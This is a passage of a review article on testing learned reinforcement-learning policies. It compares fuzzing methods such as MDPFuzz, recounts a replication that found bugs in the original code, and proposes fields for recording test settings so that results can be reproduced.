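# Comparing Testing Methods for Learned Policies: Shared Metrics, Use Cases and Setting Formats

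## Policy testing and the case for a shared evaluation

Policy testing is a branch of software testing that deals with learned policies. A learned policy is a trained model that chooses actions one step at a time, such as the controller of a walking robot or the driving model of a car. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually changes to collect more reward. Such a policy can do well on average and still fail badly from particular starting situations. Before the policy is deployed, testers look for those situations, usually in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage.

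Researchers have published dozens of studies on how to search for such failures, but it is still hard to tell which method finds them best because the studies use different simulators, definitions of failure, time limits and metrics.

### The parts of a policy test

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tested a policy on Lunar Lander, a small simulation common in reinforcement learning research. Their set-up contains every part of a policy test. A spacecraft starts at the top centre of the scene, above a landing pad. The simulator gives it an initial push, and the policy controls it from then on. *Gimitest* by Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) uses a very similar example throughout, in which the policy receives the craft's position, angle and angular velocity at each step, and whether the legs touch the ground. The policy can fire the main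 engine, the left thruster, the right thruster or nothing.

The simulator is the environment. An episode is one run, from the push to a landing, a crash or the limit of 1,000 steps. The test input is the push, given as the horizontal and vertical components of the force, each between −1000 and 1000. The input space is the set of all such pairs. The oracle, a term from software testing, is the rule that decides whether an episode passed. Under Mazouni and Gotlieb's oracle, the policy fails if the lander crashes into the ground or drifts out of view. A policy, an environment, an input space and an oracle together form a use case.

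Papers call a failed episode a failure, a fault, a crash or a bug, more or less interchangeably, which blurs the difference between failures and the underlying weaknesses, or defects, that cause them. If a lander's policy corrects too slowly whenever the push goes to the right, it will fail on many neighbouring pushes. All these failures come from one defect, so a tester who finds a thousand of them knows little more about the policy than a tester who finds five. Failures can also be rare. Mazouni and Gotlieb put their lander's failure rate, the share of possible pushes on which it fails, at about 0.5%.

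The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with four parts, ⟨S, A, R, T⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The reward function R: S × A → ℝ assigns a number to each action in each state, and the transition function T: S × A × S → [0, 1] gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on how the environment reached the current state. A deterministic policy is a function π: S → A. The goal of training is to find the π that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ⁻¹rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

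Testing begins once π no longer changes. Mazouni and Gotlieb write MDP(i, π) for the execution of π from input i, which yields a total reward and a sequence of states. With O for the oracle, a test is then a function of the input and the policy:

test(i, π) = O(MDP(i, π)) ∈ {pass, fail}

A testing method is a procedure for choosing the next i. Most of the methods discussed here are black-box methods, meaning the tester supplies i and watches the episode without access to the inside of the policy or the simulator. The notation describes a function only if the same push always produces the same episode, so Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the random parameters of their simulators, including the shape of the moon's surface.

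Much earlier work on testing neural networks looked for odd individual decisions, for instance by adding rain to a picture and checking whether the model's answer changed. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, showed that this approach works poorly for policies. They ran a driving policy 1,000 times, for 100 decisions per run, and forced some of the steering decisions hard left or hard right. Forcing one decision in a hundred never led to a collision, and forcing half of them did so in only 11.5% of runs, because the car kept recovering. An odd action is therefore weak evidence of danger, so *MDPFuzz* looks for episodes that reach a plainly bad state, such as a collision. It alters only the starting state, since changing a frame halfway through could produce a drive that makes no physical sense.

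### How testing methods choose their inputs

The simplest method is random testing, which draws inputs at random and runs an episode from each. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, describe it as the state of practice but criticize it for seldom exposing failures. On the lander, about 199 of every 200 random episodes would pass. Other methods try to find more failures per episode, but they need extra computation or assumptions.

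Fuzzing starts from a pool of inputs called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, changes it slightly, runs the result and adds it to the pool if it looks promising. Evolutionary search recombines and mutates a population of candidates over many generations. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes a version by Zolfagharian and colleagues in which the candidates are whole episodes built from existing data such as training records. The search can then proceed without running the policy, but someone has to check afterwards that the policy would act as the evolved episode assumes.

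Surrogate-guided search replaces most simulations with predictions that take little compute. Biagiola and Tonella's tool INDAGO trains a classifier on the configurations in which a policy failed or succeeded during its own training. It then alters new configurations to raise their predicted chance of failure, and runs the policy only on those with the highest predicted chance. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) adds a second goal to INDAGO, distance from the tests already selected, so that the search does not keep returning to similar configurations.

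In quality-diversity search, the tester chooses a few numbers that describe how the policy behaves in an episode, and the search keeps the worst-performing episode it has found for each distinct kind of behaviour. Metamorphic testing addresses the lack of a trustworthy oracle by comparing two related episodes. Eniser and colleagues compare a task with an easier version of itself. If a lander given the same push lands safely on rough ground but crashes on smooth ground, the policy has a defect, regardless of how either episode would be judged alone.

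Five fuzzers matter most for what follows, because Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested them side by side:

- **MDPFuzz**, by Pang and colleagues, keeps a mutated input if the policy earns less reward from it than from the original, or if the resulting sequence of states looks unlike earlier ones under a statistical model.
- **CureFuzz**, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, scores novelty with two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to imitate its output on the states met so far. Where the imitation is poor, the state is unfamiliar. The novelty score of an episode is the average squared error over its states, and the fuzzer balances it against the estimated chance of a crash.
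- **SeqDivFuzz**, by Wang and colleagues, stops an episode early when a trained network rates its states as too similar to those of earlier episodes, and spends the time on other inputs.
- **G-Model** is Kang and colleagues' name for the method of Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies*. It generates test inputs with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and steers it towards episodes that end in new states.
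- **QDFuzz** is likewise Kang and colleagues' name, in this case for the quality-diversity search of Mazouni and colleagues.

### Why published results do not add up

Each of these methods has produced favourable results. Biagiola and Tonella found 50% more failures with INDAGO than with an earlier sampling method, on a parking task, a walking humanoid and a small self-driving car. Bartlett and colleagues report up to 83% more unique failures than INDAGO on the car and up to 40% more on the parking task. Using MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues found more than 80 failures in each of five models within 12 hours, in driving, aircraft collision avoidance and two games. Even if all these results are accurate, they have no common use case, budget or baseline, so a reader who wants to test a lander cannot tell whether INDAGO or MDPFuzz would work better.

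Even papers that use the same simulator can define its input space differently. CARLA, a driving simulator that appears in many of these papers, has 406 input dimensions in Mazouni and Gotlieb's work and 66 in Kang and colleagues'. A later researcher also cannot simply reuse the failing inputs from an earlier paper on a new policy. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that most methods produce tests tailored to one policy, and that the relevance of those tests to other policies is unclear.

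In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) already found contributions so diverse in kind and maturity that they sorted them by methodology. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) analysed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, of which 57% appeared in 2023 and 2024. Many methods therefore appeared at nearly the same time, so their developers had little chance to use one another's work as a baseline. Sunba and colleagues name four challenges for the field, all of which make comparison harder: randomness that makes fault detection inconsistent, the resources needed to judge whether a test set is adequate, definitions of failure specific to reinforcement learning, and validation that relies on simple tasks and underdeveloped oracles.

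Two later studies give more direct evidence that published comparisons can be unreliable. When Mazouni and Gotlieb re-implemented MDPFuzz, its central feature did not lead to more failures. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) re-examined an earlier finding that a testing method based on reinforcement learning outperformed random search on a driving system. Under the same settings, but without a confounding factor in the treatment of collisions, the method did no better than random test generation. These cases show that a ranking can depend on details that a reader of the original paper would be unlikely to notice, though they do not show that most published comparisons are wrong.

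Mazouni and Gotlieb concluded from their own case that researchers should describe experimental settings as precisely and exhaustively as possible, in detailed supplementary material or through "a common setting format" in the files published with a paper. A unified framework for evaluating policy testing methods could support that format. It could standardise evaluation metrics such as fault discovery (how many failures a method finds, and how fast) and fault distribution (how those failures are spread). It could also implement standard use cases "that every future work would include", which researchers would run alongside more complex and specific use cases of their own.

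This proposal is a short paragraph at the end of a replication paper. It includes no formula for either metric, no specific use cases and no list of fields for the setting format. The standard use cases would supplement each paper's own experiments rather than replace them.

Two years later Gross and colleagues, from the same laboratory in Oslo, wrote that the various kinds of policy testing still lacked mature, unified tool support. They attribute this to the diverse requirements of methods and tasks and to differences between the underlying software libraries. OpenAI Gym, for example, typically reports the end of an episode with a single "done" flag, while its successor Gymnasium distinguishes an episode that reached a true end from one that hit a time limit. A lander that crashes has reached a true end, while one still hovering at step 1,000 has hit the time limit. An oracle written for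 one library may therefore need rewriting for the other.

### The 2026 comparison by Kang and colleagues

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues at Tianjin University published a diagnosis that agrees with the Oslo group's and goes further. They first criticize missing baselines. Authors often evaluate new methods in isolation, leave out random testing, or compare against different versions of the same program. They also question fairness, since parameter settings, metrics and tasks vary from paper to paper. Some authors never try a complex environment, and others never measure how varied their failures are. Finally, they find too little attention to usefulness. A long list of failures is useful if it helps someone repair the policy or predict a crash, but few papers check whether it does.

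Their own study puts the five fuzzers and random testing through the same trials in three environments.

| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive an underpowered car out of a valley | Walk a two-legged robot over rough terrain | Drive a car through city traffic |
| Test input | 2 numbers, of which 1 varies | 15 numbers, all of which vary | 66 numbers, of which 63 vary |
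| Failure | Car does not reach the top within 200 steps | Robot falls within 300 steps | Car collides, or does not arrive within 200 steps |
| Failure rate of the policy | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Starting inputs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Kang and colleagues chose policies with low failure rates because policies that fail easily could hide the differences between methods. Each method had five 12-hour runs per environment with different random seeds, all on the same hardware and with the settings its authors recommend. That makes 90 runs, or up to 1,080 hours of testing. A failure counted only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same test input, because a start from which every policy fails is not evidence of a fault in the one under test. The researchers measured how many unique failures each method found, how varied they were and how quickly it found them. On BipedalWalker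 alone, they also used the failures to retrain the policy and to train a monitor that predicts crashes.

The study's rankings are limited in two ways. First, Kang and colleagues tested an updated version of MDPFuzz, which they adopted in light of Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication, so its scores are not evidence that the program Pang and colleagues first released works well. Second, the study covers only fuzzers, including quality-diversity search, that test single policies and have code others can run. It does not include INDAGO or metamorphic testing, so it adds little to the comparison between families of methods.

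## The MDPFuzz replication: a published comparison re-run

As far as Mazouni and Gotlieb know, MDPFuzz is the first policy testing method anyone has tried to replicate. They chose it because it works on many kinds of policy and several groups had already built on it or used it as a baseline. They had also found severe bugs in the released program. In the reproduction part of their study, they reran the original program, both as released and with corrections. In the replication part, they wrote a new program from the published description and tried it on more use cases.

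Researchers agree that MDPFuzz finds failures but disagree about the value of its coverage guidance, which steers the search towards episodes unlike those already run. This guidance is the method's most distinctive and most computationally intensive part. Pang and colleagues concluded that it helps find more failures, but Mazouni and Gotlieb concluded that it does not.

### How MDPFuzz works

MDPFuzz first fills a pool with N random test inputs. It runs an episode from each and stores the total reward, a sensitivity value and a coverage value.

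Sensitivity estimates how sharply the policy's performance changes around an input. The fuzzer adds a small random perturbation Δs to the input s, runs a second episode and compares the two rewards. Pang and colleagues define it as

sensitivity(s) = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖

where r is the reward from the original input, r_Δ is the reward from the perturbed one and ‖Δs‖ is the size of the perturbation. Suppose a lander earns 220 from one push and 180 from a push that differs by 5 units. The sensitivity is then 40/5 = 8. Mazouni and Gotlieb describe the measure as the reward difference alone, without the division, so even this simple definition differs between the two papers.

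Once the pool is full, the fuzzer repeats the following steps until its budget runs out:

1. It selects an input from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. From a pool of three inputs with sensitivities 8, 1 and 1, it would pick the first 80% of the time.
2. It mutates the input with a small random change that stays inside the input space.
3. It runs the policy from the mutated input and records the reward and the sequence of states.
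4. If the oracle marks the episode as failed, it saves the mutated input as a result.
5. If the episode passed, it adds the mutated input to the pool on either of two conditions: the reward is lower than the parent input's, or the coverage value is below a threshold τ.

Coverage here is a probability density, so a low value means that the episode is new. For an episode with states s₀ to s_{M−1}, the formula is

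d = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), for t from 0 to M − 2

Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one. Because the environment is a Markov decision process, earlier states add no information, and the product of the ratios is the density of the whole episode.

The true densities are unknown, so the fuzzer estimates them with two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A Gaussian mixture model is a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions, which can approximate any smooth density. Fitting the models from scratch after every episode would be slow, so Pang and colleagues instead update running statistics, with a weight γ that sets how much each new observation counts, in a procedure they call DynEM. In their example, an episode has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer adds its input to the pool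 and updates the models with its states. The episode's density then rises to 0.048, and the fuzzer no longer treats similar episodes as new.

Estimating density with the mixture models is much faster than comparing each new episode with every earlier one. On a driving task, Pang and colleagues needed 54 seconds to compare an episode with 1,000 earlier ones, but only 0.25 seconds to compute the density, however many episodes came before. In their 12-hour runs, the fuzzer got through one mutated input about every 12 seconds on the CARLA driving simulator, but about every 0.27 seconds on a simple aircraft simulation. A density calculation of around 0.25 seconds therefore hardly matters on CARLA but could take up most of the testing time on the aircraft task.

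An ablation tests whether the extra computation is worthwhile by removing it and running the rest. Mazouni and Gotlieb call the ablated version Fuzzer. It still selects inputs by sensitivity, but it adds a mutated input to the pool only if the reward falls. It has no mixture models, so it doesn't need K, τ or γ.

### What Pang and colleagues reported

Pang and colleagues tested five policies in four environments. Two policies drive in CARLA. Of the other three, one controls an aircraft in a neural-network version of the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, one controls three agents that must reach landmarks without colliding in the game Cooperative Navigation (Coop Navi), and one controls the two-legged robot in Bipedal Walker. For each policy, the researchers ran MDPFuzz with and without coverage guidance, from the same starting inputs, for 12 hours. They plotted the failures over time and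 called the gap between the curves "strong evidence" that the guidance is useful.

Pang and colleagues give a number for only one of these gaps, the one on ACAS Xu. The two versions found similar numbers of failures for about four hours. The version without coverage then found hardly anything new and soon stopped, while the full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours. Pang and colleagues explain that the version without coverage ran out of seeds. However, the published algorithm has no step that removes an input from the pool, so the program that produced the curve may have differed from it.

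They also compared how much of the state space each version explored, by plotting the mixture models that each had built. The version without guidance must therefore have kept computing its mixture models, at least in the runs behind the plots. If it also did so in the 12-hour comparison, it spent all the time that coverage takes without using the result, which would have made coverage guidance look better than it is. The plots can't confirm that it did, because they probably come from separate runs. The project's supplementary page, *evaluation results*, gives a running time of one hour for its versions of the plots.

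The comparison also had no random testing baseline, so readers could not tell how many failures random testing would have found in the same 12 hours. Randomly mutated inputs appear only in an analysis of neuron activations, where Pang and colleagues found that they mostly resemble normal inputs.

### Errors in the released program

The most serious errors that Mazouni and Gotlieb found were in Coop Navi. When the program added a starting state to the pool, it stored a reference to the simulator's live state instead of a copy. The live state changes during the episode, so the pool filled with final states, in which the agents had already collided or reached their landmarks. An episode that starts from a mutated final state is likely to be very short.

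A second error in Coop Navi affected sensitivity. While filling the pool, the program generated perturbed inputs but never reset the simulator to them. With only the storage error corrected, the program would have run the same input twice, so every sensitivity would have been zero. Mazouni and Gotlieb could not test that combination because it caused fatal errors.

In Bipedal Walker, a test input is a sequence of ground types, such as stairs and stumps. The program's code for ensuring that a mutated sequence differs from its parent had been commented out. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that, as a result, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

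Code for the ablated version, on which the paper's main comparison depends, existed only for Bipedal Walker, and it still computed coverage without using it. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about the other use cases, the original authors suggested changing only the condition that determines which inputs enter the pool. That change would also leave the overhead of computing coverage in place.

The paper's preprint gives K = 10, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, but the program used different settings. It set γ to 0.1 for all four environments, τ to 0.1 for ACAS Xu and CARLA, and K to 1 for Coop Navi, which reduces each mixture to a single bell curve. The original authors confirmed the preprint's values and said they had later modified the code for testing and debugging. The paper also describes filling the pool with two hours of random sampling, but the program took a number of inputs instead of a duration.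 The authors confirmed the two hours but did not explain the difference.

Two further differences were deliberate. The program capped every ratio in the coverage formula at 1:

d = p(s₀) × ∏ min(1, p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ))

A probability cannot exceed 1 but a density can, so the cap changes the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb assumed the cap was an intended simplification. The program also updated the single-state model with only the first state of each episode, and the pair model with only 10% of the states. The original authors defended these limited updates as a good compromise between speed and accuracy. They added that the mixture models are not powerful enough for long sequences and could overestimate them.

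It is hard to say which of these errors affected the published results, because the code changed afterwards. Qi Pang, the paper's first author, publicly archived a version of it on 30 April 2022 as *Qi-Pang/MDPFuzz* (2022), but Mazouni and Gotlieb refer to the live repository. They acknowledge that the authors answered their questions, and that the conference had labelled the code "available", a weaker label than "reproducible".

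### Running the original program again

For the reproduction, Mazouni and Gotlieb restored the preprint's settings and the two-hour sampling phase. They created the missing Fuzzer baselines by copying the MDPFuzz code and disabling everything related to coverage, including its computation. They ran each version three times, for 12 hours per run after sampling, and doubled both periods for CARLA because its episodes take a long time.

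With the bugs corrected, Fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four use cases, and MDPFuzz stayed ahead only on CARLA. Much of Fuzzer's advantage came from speed. In each of those three use cases, it needed less than half of the 12 hours to run as many episodes as MDPFuzz ran in the full time. On CARLA, it needed 16 of the 24 hours. Fuzzer also found more failures for the same number of episodes in the other three use cases, so speed was not the only factor.

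Correcting the mutations in Bipedal Walker did not change the results, but correcting Coop Navi reversed them. MDPFuzz beat Fuzzer in the two Coop Navi versions that still contained errors, as in the original paper, but lost when both errors were fixed. The corrected version also ran fewer than half as many episodes, as expected if the faulty versions started episodes from states where the game was nearly over. Mazouni and Gotlieb infer that the errors were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation. This is plausible because the errors are enough to produce the published ranking, but the evidence is indirect and comes from three runs per version.

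The errors don't explain the original results for ACAS Xu and Bipedal Walker. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues built their baseline the way they later recommended by email, by disabling one condition and leaving the coverage computation running. This would have cancelled Fuzzer's speed advantage, but it would not explain why Fuzzer also does better per episode, so part of the discrepancy remains unexplained.

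### A new implementation on seven use cases

For the replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb followed the published pseudocode strictly, without the cap or the partial updates. They kept the four original use cases and added three: Cart Pole, Taxi and the Lunar Lander task from the previous section. In Cart Pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and drives to a destination on a grid. Mazouni and Gotlieb enlarged this grid to 18 by 13 cells to make trying every starting state impractical.

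Mazouni and Gotlieb also added random testing. Each method had 5,000 episodes, which for the fuzzers included a sampling phase of 1,000 inputs. They ran everything with five random seeds, or three for CARLA, and compared the medians.

| Use case | Original program, corrected | New implementation |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fuzzer ahead | Fuzzer ahead by 175% |
| Bipedal Walker | Fuzzer ahead | Little difference |
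| Coop Navi | Fuzzer ahead | Little difference |
| CARLA | MDPFuzz ahead | Fuzzer ahead by 33% |
| Cart Pole | Not tested | Little difference |
| Taxi | Not tested | Little difference |
| Lunar Lander | Not tested | All three methods level |

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in every use case except Lunar Lander, so selecting and mutating inputs helps. The tie on Lunar Lander surprised Mazouni and Gotlieb, because an exhaustive map of the failures showed dense regions that a fuzzer should be able to exploit. MDPFuzz never found clearly more failures than Fuzzer. In every use case except CARLA, it took more than twice as long as Fuzzer and spent more time computing coverage than running the policy.

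CARLA is the only use case where the reproduction and the replication gave conflicting results. A likely cause is that the two programs compute coverage differently. Mazouni and Gotlieb do not list the cap or the partial updates among their changes to the original program, so the reproduction presumably tested the modified formula, while the replication tested the published one. The modified formula may work better on CARLA. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only three runs per method and Mazouni and Gotlieb know of no way to control all of CARLA's randomness, such as which way other cars turn at an intersection. The change from hours to episodes cannot explain the conflict, because an episode budget ignores the time MDPFuzz spends on its slow computation and so should have helped it.

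Poorly chosen settings could also have hurt MDPFuzz's performance. Mazouni and Gotlieb first tried τ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and saw little effect. Most coverage values were either near zero or extremely large, so almost any threshold would separate them the same way. Such extremes are likely because the formula multiplies a long series of ratios. They then tried 20 combinations of K, from 6 to 14, and γ, up to 0.2. Smaller values sometimes improved results slightly, but no combination did well enough across the use cases to justify the mixture models.

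The episode budget is a more serious limitation. On ACAS Xu, Pang and colleagues ran 161,628 mutated inputs in 12 hours and saw a benefit from coverage only after about four hours. A run of 5,000 episodes ends long before that point, so the replication alone can't rule out a late benefit. The reproduction is better evidence here because it lasted the full 12 hours and Fuzzer still performed better on ACAS Xu. A larger replication would take a lot of time. Mazouni and Gotlieb say in the instructions published with their code that setting up and running the CARLA experiments took them about three months, and they advise others not to try.

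Mazouni and Gotlieb acknowledge some limits. They had studied the original code closely before writing their own, which could have influenced it, and other policies or use cases might have given different results. They recommend simpler methods such as Fuzzer over MDPFuzz's coverage model, but call for more research before anyone extends this advice to coverage guidance in general. The evidence supports that narrower conclusion, since it counts against only one way of measuring novelty, in a few environments.

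### How the errors affect later comparisons

Other researchers were already using MDPFuzz as a baseline when the replication appeared. He et al. compared it with their curiosity-driven method, CureFuzz, which reused MDPFuzz's mutation code. On Bipedal Walker, CureFuzz found an average of 658 failures and MDPFuzz found 126. If the mutation code still had its error, both methods would have wasted some episodes, which would lower the totals but might not change the ranking.

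The difference in speed makes the gap harder to interpret. In a timing comparison on the same task, He and colleagues report 0.970 seconds for MDPFuzz and 0.011 for CureFuzz. The comparison with MDPFuzz therefore cannot show by itself how much of the improvement comes from curiosity and how much from dropping a slow calculation. Fuzzer would be the natural baseline for separating the two, since it drops the calculation and adds nothing in its place.

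The name "MDPFuzz" has also become ambiguous. In their 2026 comparison, Kang and colleagues tested an "updated version" of MDPFuzz, which found the most failures in all three environments. They do not say whether it includes the mixture models, but their results suggest that it does not. They attribute its success to lightweight guidance with little overhead, and on BipedalWalker it ran about 81% as many episodes as random testing in the same time. In the replication, MDPFuzz with coverage switched on took more than twice as long as Fuzzer on that task. The updated version is therefore probably close to Fuzzer, which Pang and colleagues used as the weaker baseline, although its name could lead readers to credit coverage guidance for its results.

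### What a shared framework would have caught

The standard metrics, use cases and setting format that Mazouni and Gotlieb proposed would have caught only some of these errors.

| Problem | What would have exposed or prevented it | What would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Final states in the Coop Navi pool | A standard use case with a tested reset function | A setting record, which would list the intended starting states |
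| Perturbed inputs never run in Coop Navi | Shared fuzzer code that checks which inputs it has run | A standard use case, since the error was in how the fuzzer used it |
| Mutations that change nothing in Bipedal Walker | A standard use case with a tested mutation function | Standard metrics, since the failure counts hardly changed |
| Missing or slowed-down Fuzzer baseline | Shared code for the baselines | Standard use cases and metrics |
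| Different K, τ and γ | A setting record that the program writes as it runs | A setting record that someone copies from the paper |
| Sampling by number instead of hours | A setting record with a field for the sampling budget | Standard metrics |
| Modified coverage formula | Shared method code with known outputs for sample episodes | A setting record that lists only parameters |
| Uncontrolled randomness | A standard use case that runs the same input twice and compares | A recorded random seed, if the simulator ignores it |

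Standard metrics are the weakest safeguard in this case. Pang and colleagues counted failures over time, which the proposal calls fault discovery, and the faulty programs produced believable curves. A standard metric makes results from two working programs comparable, but it can't show whether the programs work.

Solving several of the problems would have required shared code for the testing methods themselves, which the proposal does not list. Mazouni and Gotlieb have written some of this code. Their package, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, has a random testing procedure and a single fuzzer that runs with or without coverage guidance. Anyone who installs it to run MDPFuzz also gets two baselines, random testing and the fuzzer without coverage guidance.

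The package keeps the fuzzer separate from the use case. For each new environment, the user writes a component that generates and mutates inputs, loads the policy and runs the episodes. The original program had a copy of the fuzzer inside each use case, so correcting one copy did not change the others. However, users can still write a faulty reset or mutation function in their own component, so sharing the fuzzer code cannot prevent an error like the one in Bipedal Walker unless the use cases are shared and tested too.

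## Recording a test setting so that others can run it

Shared code helps only if other researchers can run it under the original test conditions. Mazouni and Gotlieb proposed a common setting format for this purpose but did not list its fields. The fields below cover details that published studies have differed on or left out. Some describe the use case, and the others describe how a testing method ran on it.

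### Fields that describe the use case

The record starts with the environment and the version of every library that affects an episode. Kang and colleagues needed different software for each of their three environments: Gymnasium 1.2.2 for MountainCar, the much older Gym 0.19.0 for BipedalWalker and CARLA 0.9.15 for driving. Every Gymnasium environment has a name and a version number. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that, by convention, the number goes up whenever a change alters the environment's behaviour. Without the version number, a researcher could run a policy under altered physics and attribute the difference in results to the testing method. Changing the simulator has a larger effect, since most results from one driving simulator do not reappear in another, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025).

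The policy checkpoint is the file of trained weights. The name of the training algorithm is not enough, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce policies with different weaknesses. Kang and colleagues could not obtain the CARLA policies from earlier studies, so they tested Roach, one of the nine pretrained driving policies that Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2025) collected in *PCLA*.

The stage of training also matters. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, took 4,547 configurations from the training log of a parking policy and reran them on the finished policy. Only 91 outcomes changed, but 71 of those were recorded failures that became passes, roughly 60% of all recorded failures.

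The record needs to list every dimension of the input space, with its unit, its bounds and whether the testing method may change it. Narrower bounds can hide failures. For example, a search that limited the lander's pushes to between −500 and 500 would miss every failure outside that range. Recording which dimensions are frozen is just as important. A MountainCar input consists of a position and a velocity, but Kang and colleagues froze the velocity, so their search covered a line instead of a plane.

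Validity constraints exclude impossible tasks that the bounds would allow. In Bipedal Walker, Pang and colleagues kept the first 20 frames flat and put flat ground between hurdles, so that an ideal walker could always get through. A researcher who didn't know these constraints might place hurdles back to back and count unavoidable falls as failures.

Episode length can determine whether a policy passes a test. Pang and colleagues ran one CARLA policy for 100 frames and another for 200. A crash at frame 150 would be caught only under the 200-frame limit.

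The record must also list each random element and the value at which the tester fixed it. For example, the same push could produce a different outcome on a moon surface other than the one Mazouni and Gotlieb used. The last field is the oracle, preferably as runnable code with its thresholds, because a phrase such as "fails to land" does not specify whether a lander still hovering at the last step has failed.

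### Fields that describe the run

The mutation operator is the rule for changing an input. Pang and colleagues added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the vehicles' positions in CARLA. If a later researcher used much larger steps, the fuzzer would behave almost like random testing, while much smaller steps would tend to produce near-copies of the same failure.

The record should include the starting inputs themselves, because readers cannot tell from their number alone whether a comparison was fair. By default, Biagiola and Tonella's tool INDAGO starts its search from failures recorded during training. This gives it an advantage over a method that starts from random inputs, and the search may return a failure that was already recorded. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only new failures.

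A record of a test setting needs exact values for the method's parameters. A reader can't reconstruct "recommended" settings, such as those in Kang and colleagues' study, when the method's paper and code disagree, as they did for MDPFuzz.

A budget in hours means little unless the hardware and the task are also recorded. In 12 hours on the same machine, the updated MDPFuzz ran an average of 359,301 test cases on BipedalWalker and 1,909 on CARLA. The budget field should therefore record both hours and episodes, and whether they include the initial sampling.

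Random seeds determine the testing method's own random choices. On CARLA, the updated MDPFuzz found an average of 291 unique failures over five runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of that average. A researcher who reran it once without knowing the original seeds could get a very different count without making a mistake.

Raw logs list every test input with its outcome and, ideally, the states and actions of the episode. They are needed to apply a new oracle or a new way of counting to old results. A simulator's default logs may not be enough. For example, CARLA does not record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in the scene, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). A record might therefore list 100 vehicles when fewer were on the road.

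### Two records for "CARLA"

Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication and Kang and colleagues' comparison both include a use case called CARLA. The table gives a compact record of each, based on the published articles. "Not given" means a reader would have to look for the value in the code. "Inherited" means the value comes from Pang and colleagues' original use case.

| Field | Mazouni and Gotlieb | Kang and colleagues |
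|---|---|---|
| Simulator version | Not given | 0.9.15 |
| Policy | Not given; the original study had two | Roach, with 1.5 million weights |
| Input space | 406 dimensions | 66 dimensions |
| Dimensions that vary | Not given | 63; the article does not name the 3 frozen ones |
| Bounds | Not given | Not given |
| Validity | CARLA's own check (inherited) | A second policy must succeed from the same input |
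| Mutation operator | Small random noise (inherited) | Not given |
| Starting inputs | 1,000, sampled at random | 100 |
| Episode length | Not given; 100 or 200 frames in the original | 200 steps |
| Environment randomness | Partly uncontrolled | Not given |
| Oracle | Collision (inherited) | Collision, or no arrival within 200 steps |
| Method parameters | K = 10, τ = γ = 0.01 for MDPFuzz | As each method's authors recommend |
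| Budget | 5,000 episodes | 12 hours, or about 1,900 to 2,400 episodes |
| Runs | 3; seed values not given | 5; seed values not given |
| Raw logs | Data published with the code | Data published with the code |

The 66-number input space does not appear to be part of the 406-number one. Pang and colleagues describe their input as the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, so most of the 406 numbers probably place other cars. Kang and colleagues' 66 numbers also cover the weather and the start and end of the route. They write that they follow the experimental settings of existing work, citing both the original MDPFuzz paper and the replication, but that statement can't replace a record of the settings they used.

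The number of dimensions also changes how far a mutation moves an input. If a fuzzer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of d numbers, the input moves a distance of about √d, which is about 20 for 406 dimensions and 8 for 63. The same noise setting would therefore move an input about two and a half times as far in the larger space. The two studies may have used different noise, but the articles do not include enough detail to check.

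The oracles can also give different results for the same drive. A car that never moves and is never hit would pass the collision oracle but fail Kang and colleagues' oracle, because it never arrives.

Kang and colleagues' updated MDPFuzz found 85% more unique failures than random testing on CARLA. In the replication, both fuzzers also beat random testing. This agreement is some evidence that fuzzing helps on CARLA, but the sizes of the two advantages are not comparable. Any difference could come from the policy, the input space, the oracle, the budget or the rule for counting failures, and the two results are not enough to separate these causes.

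### How Gimitest connects a method to an environment

Gimitest, the open-source tool by Gross and colleagues, standardises part of this setting in code. It assumes that an environment has a reset function, which begins an episode and returns the first observation, and a step function, which carries out one action and returns the result. Towers and colleagues define a reset as drawing the starting state at random from a distribution. This suits training, but a tester needs to choose the starting state, and Gross and colleagues point out that most environment interfaces don't allow this.

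Gimitest solves this problem by wrapping both functions in additional code, which leaves the environment's own code unchanged. The tester fills in hooks, which are functions that Gimitest calls at fixed moments:

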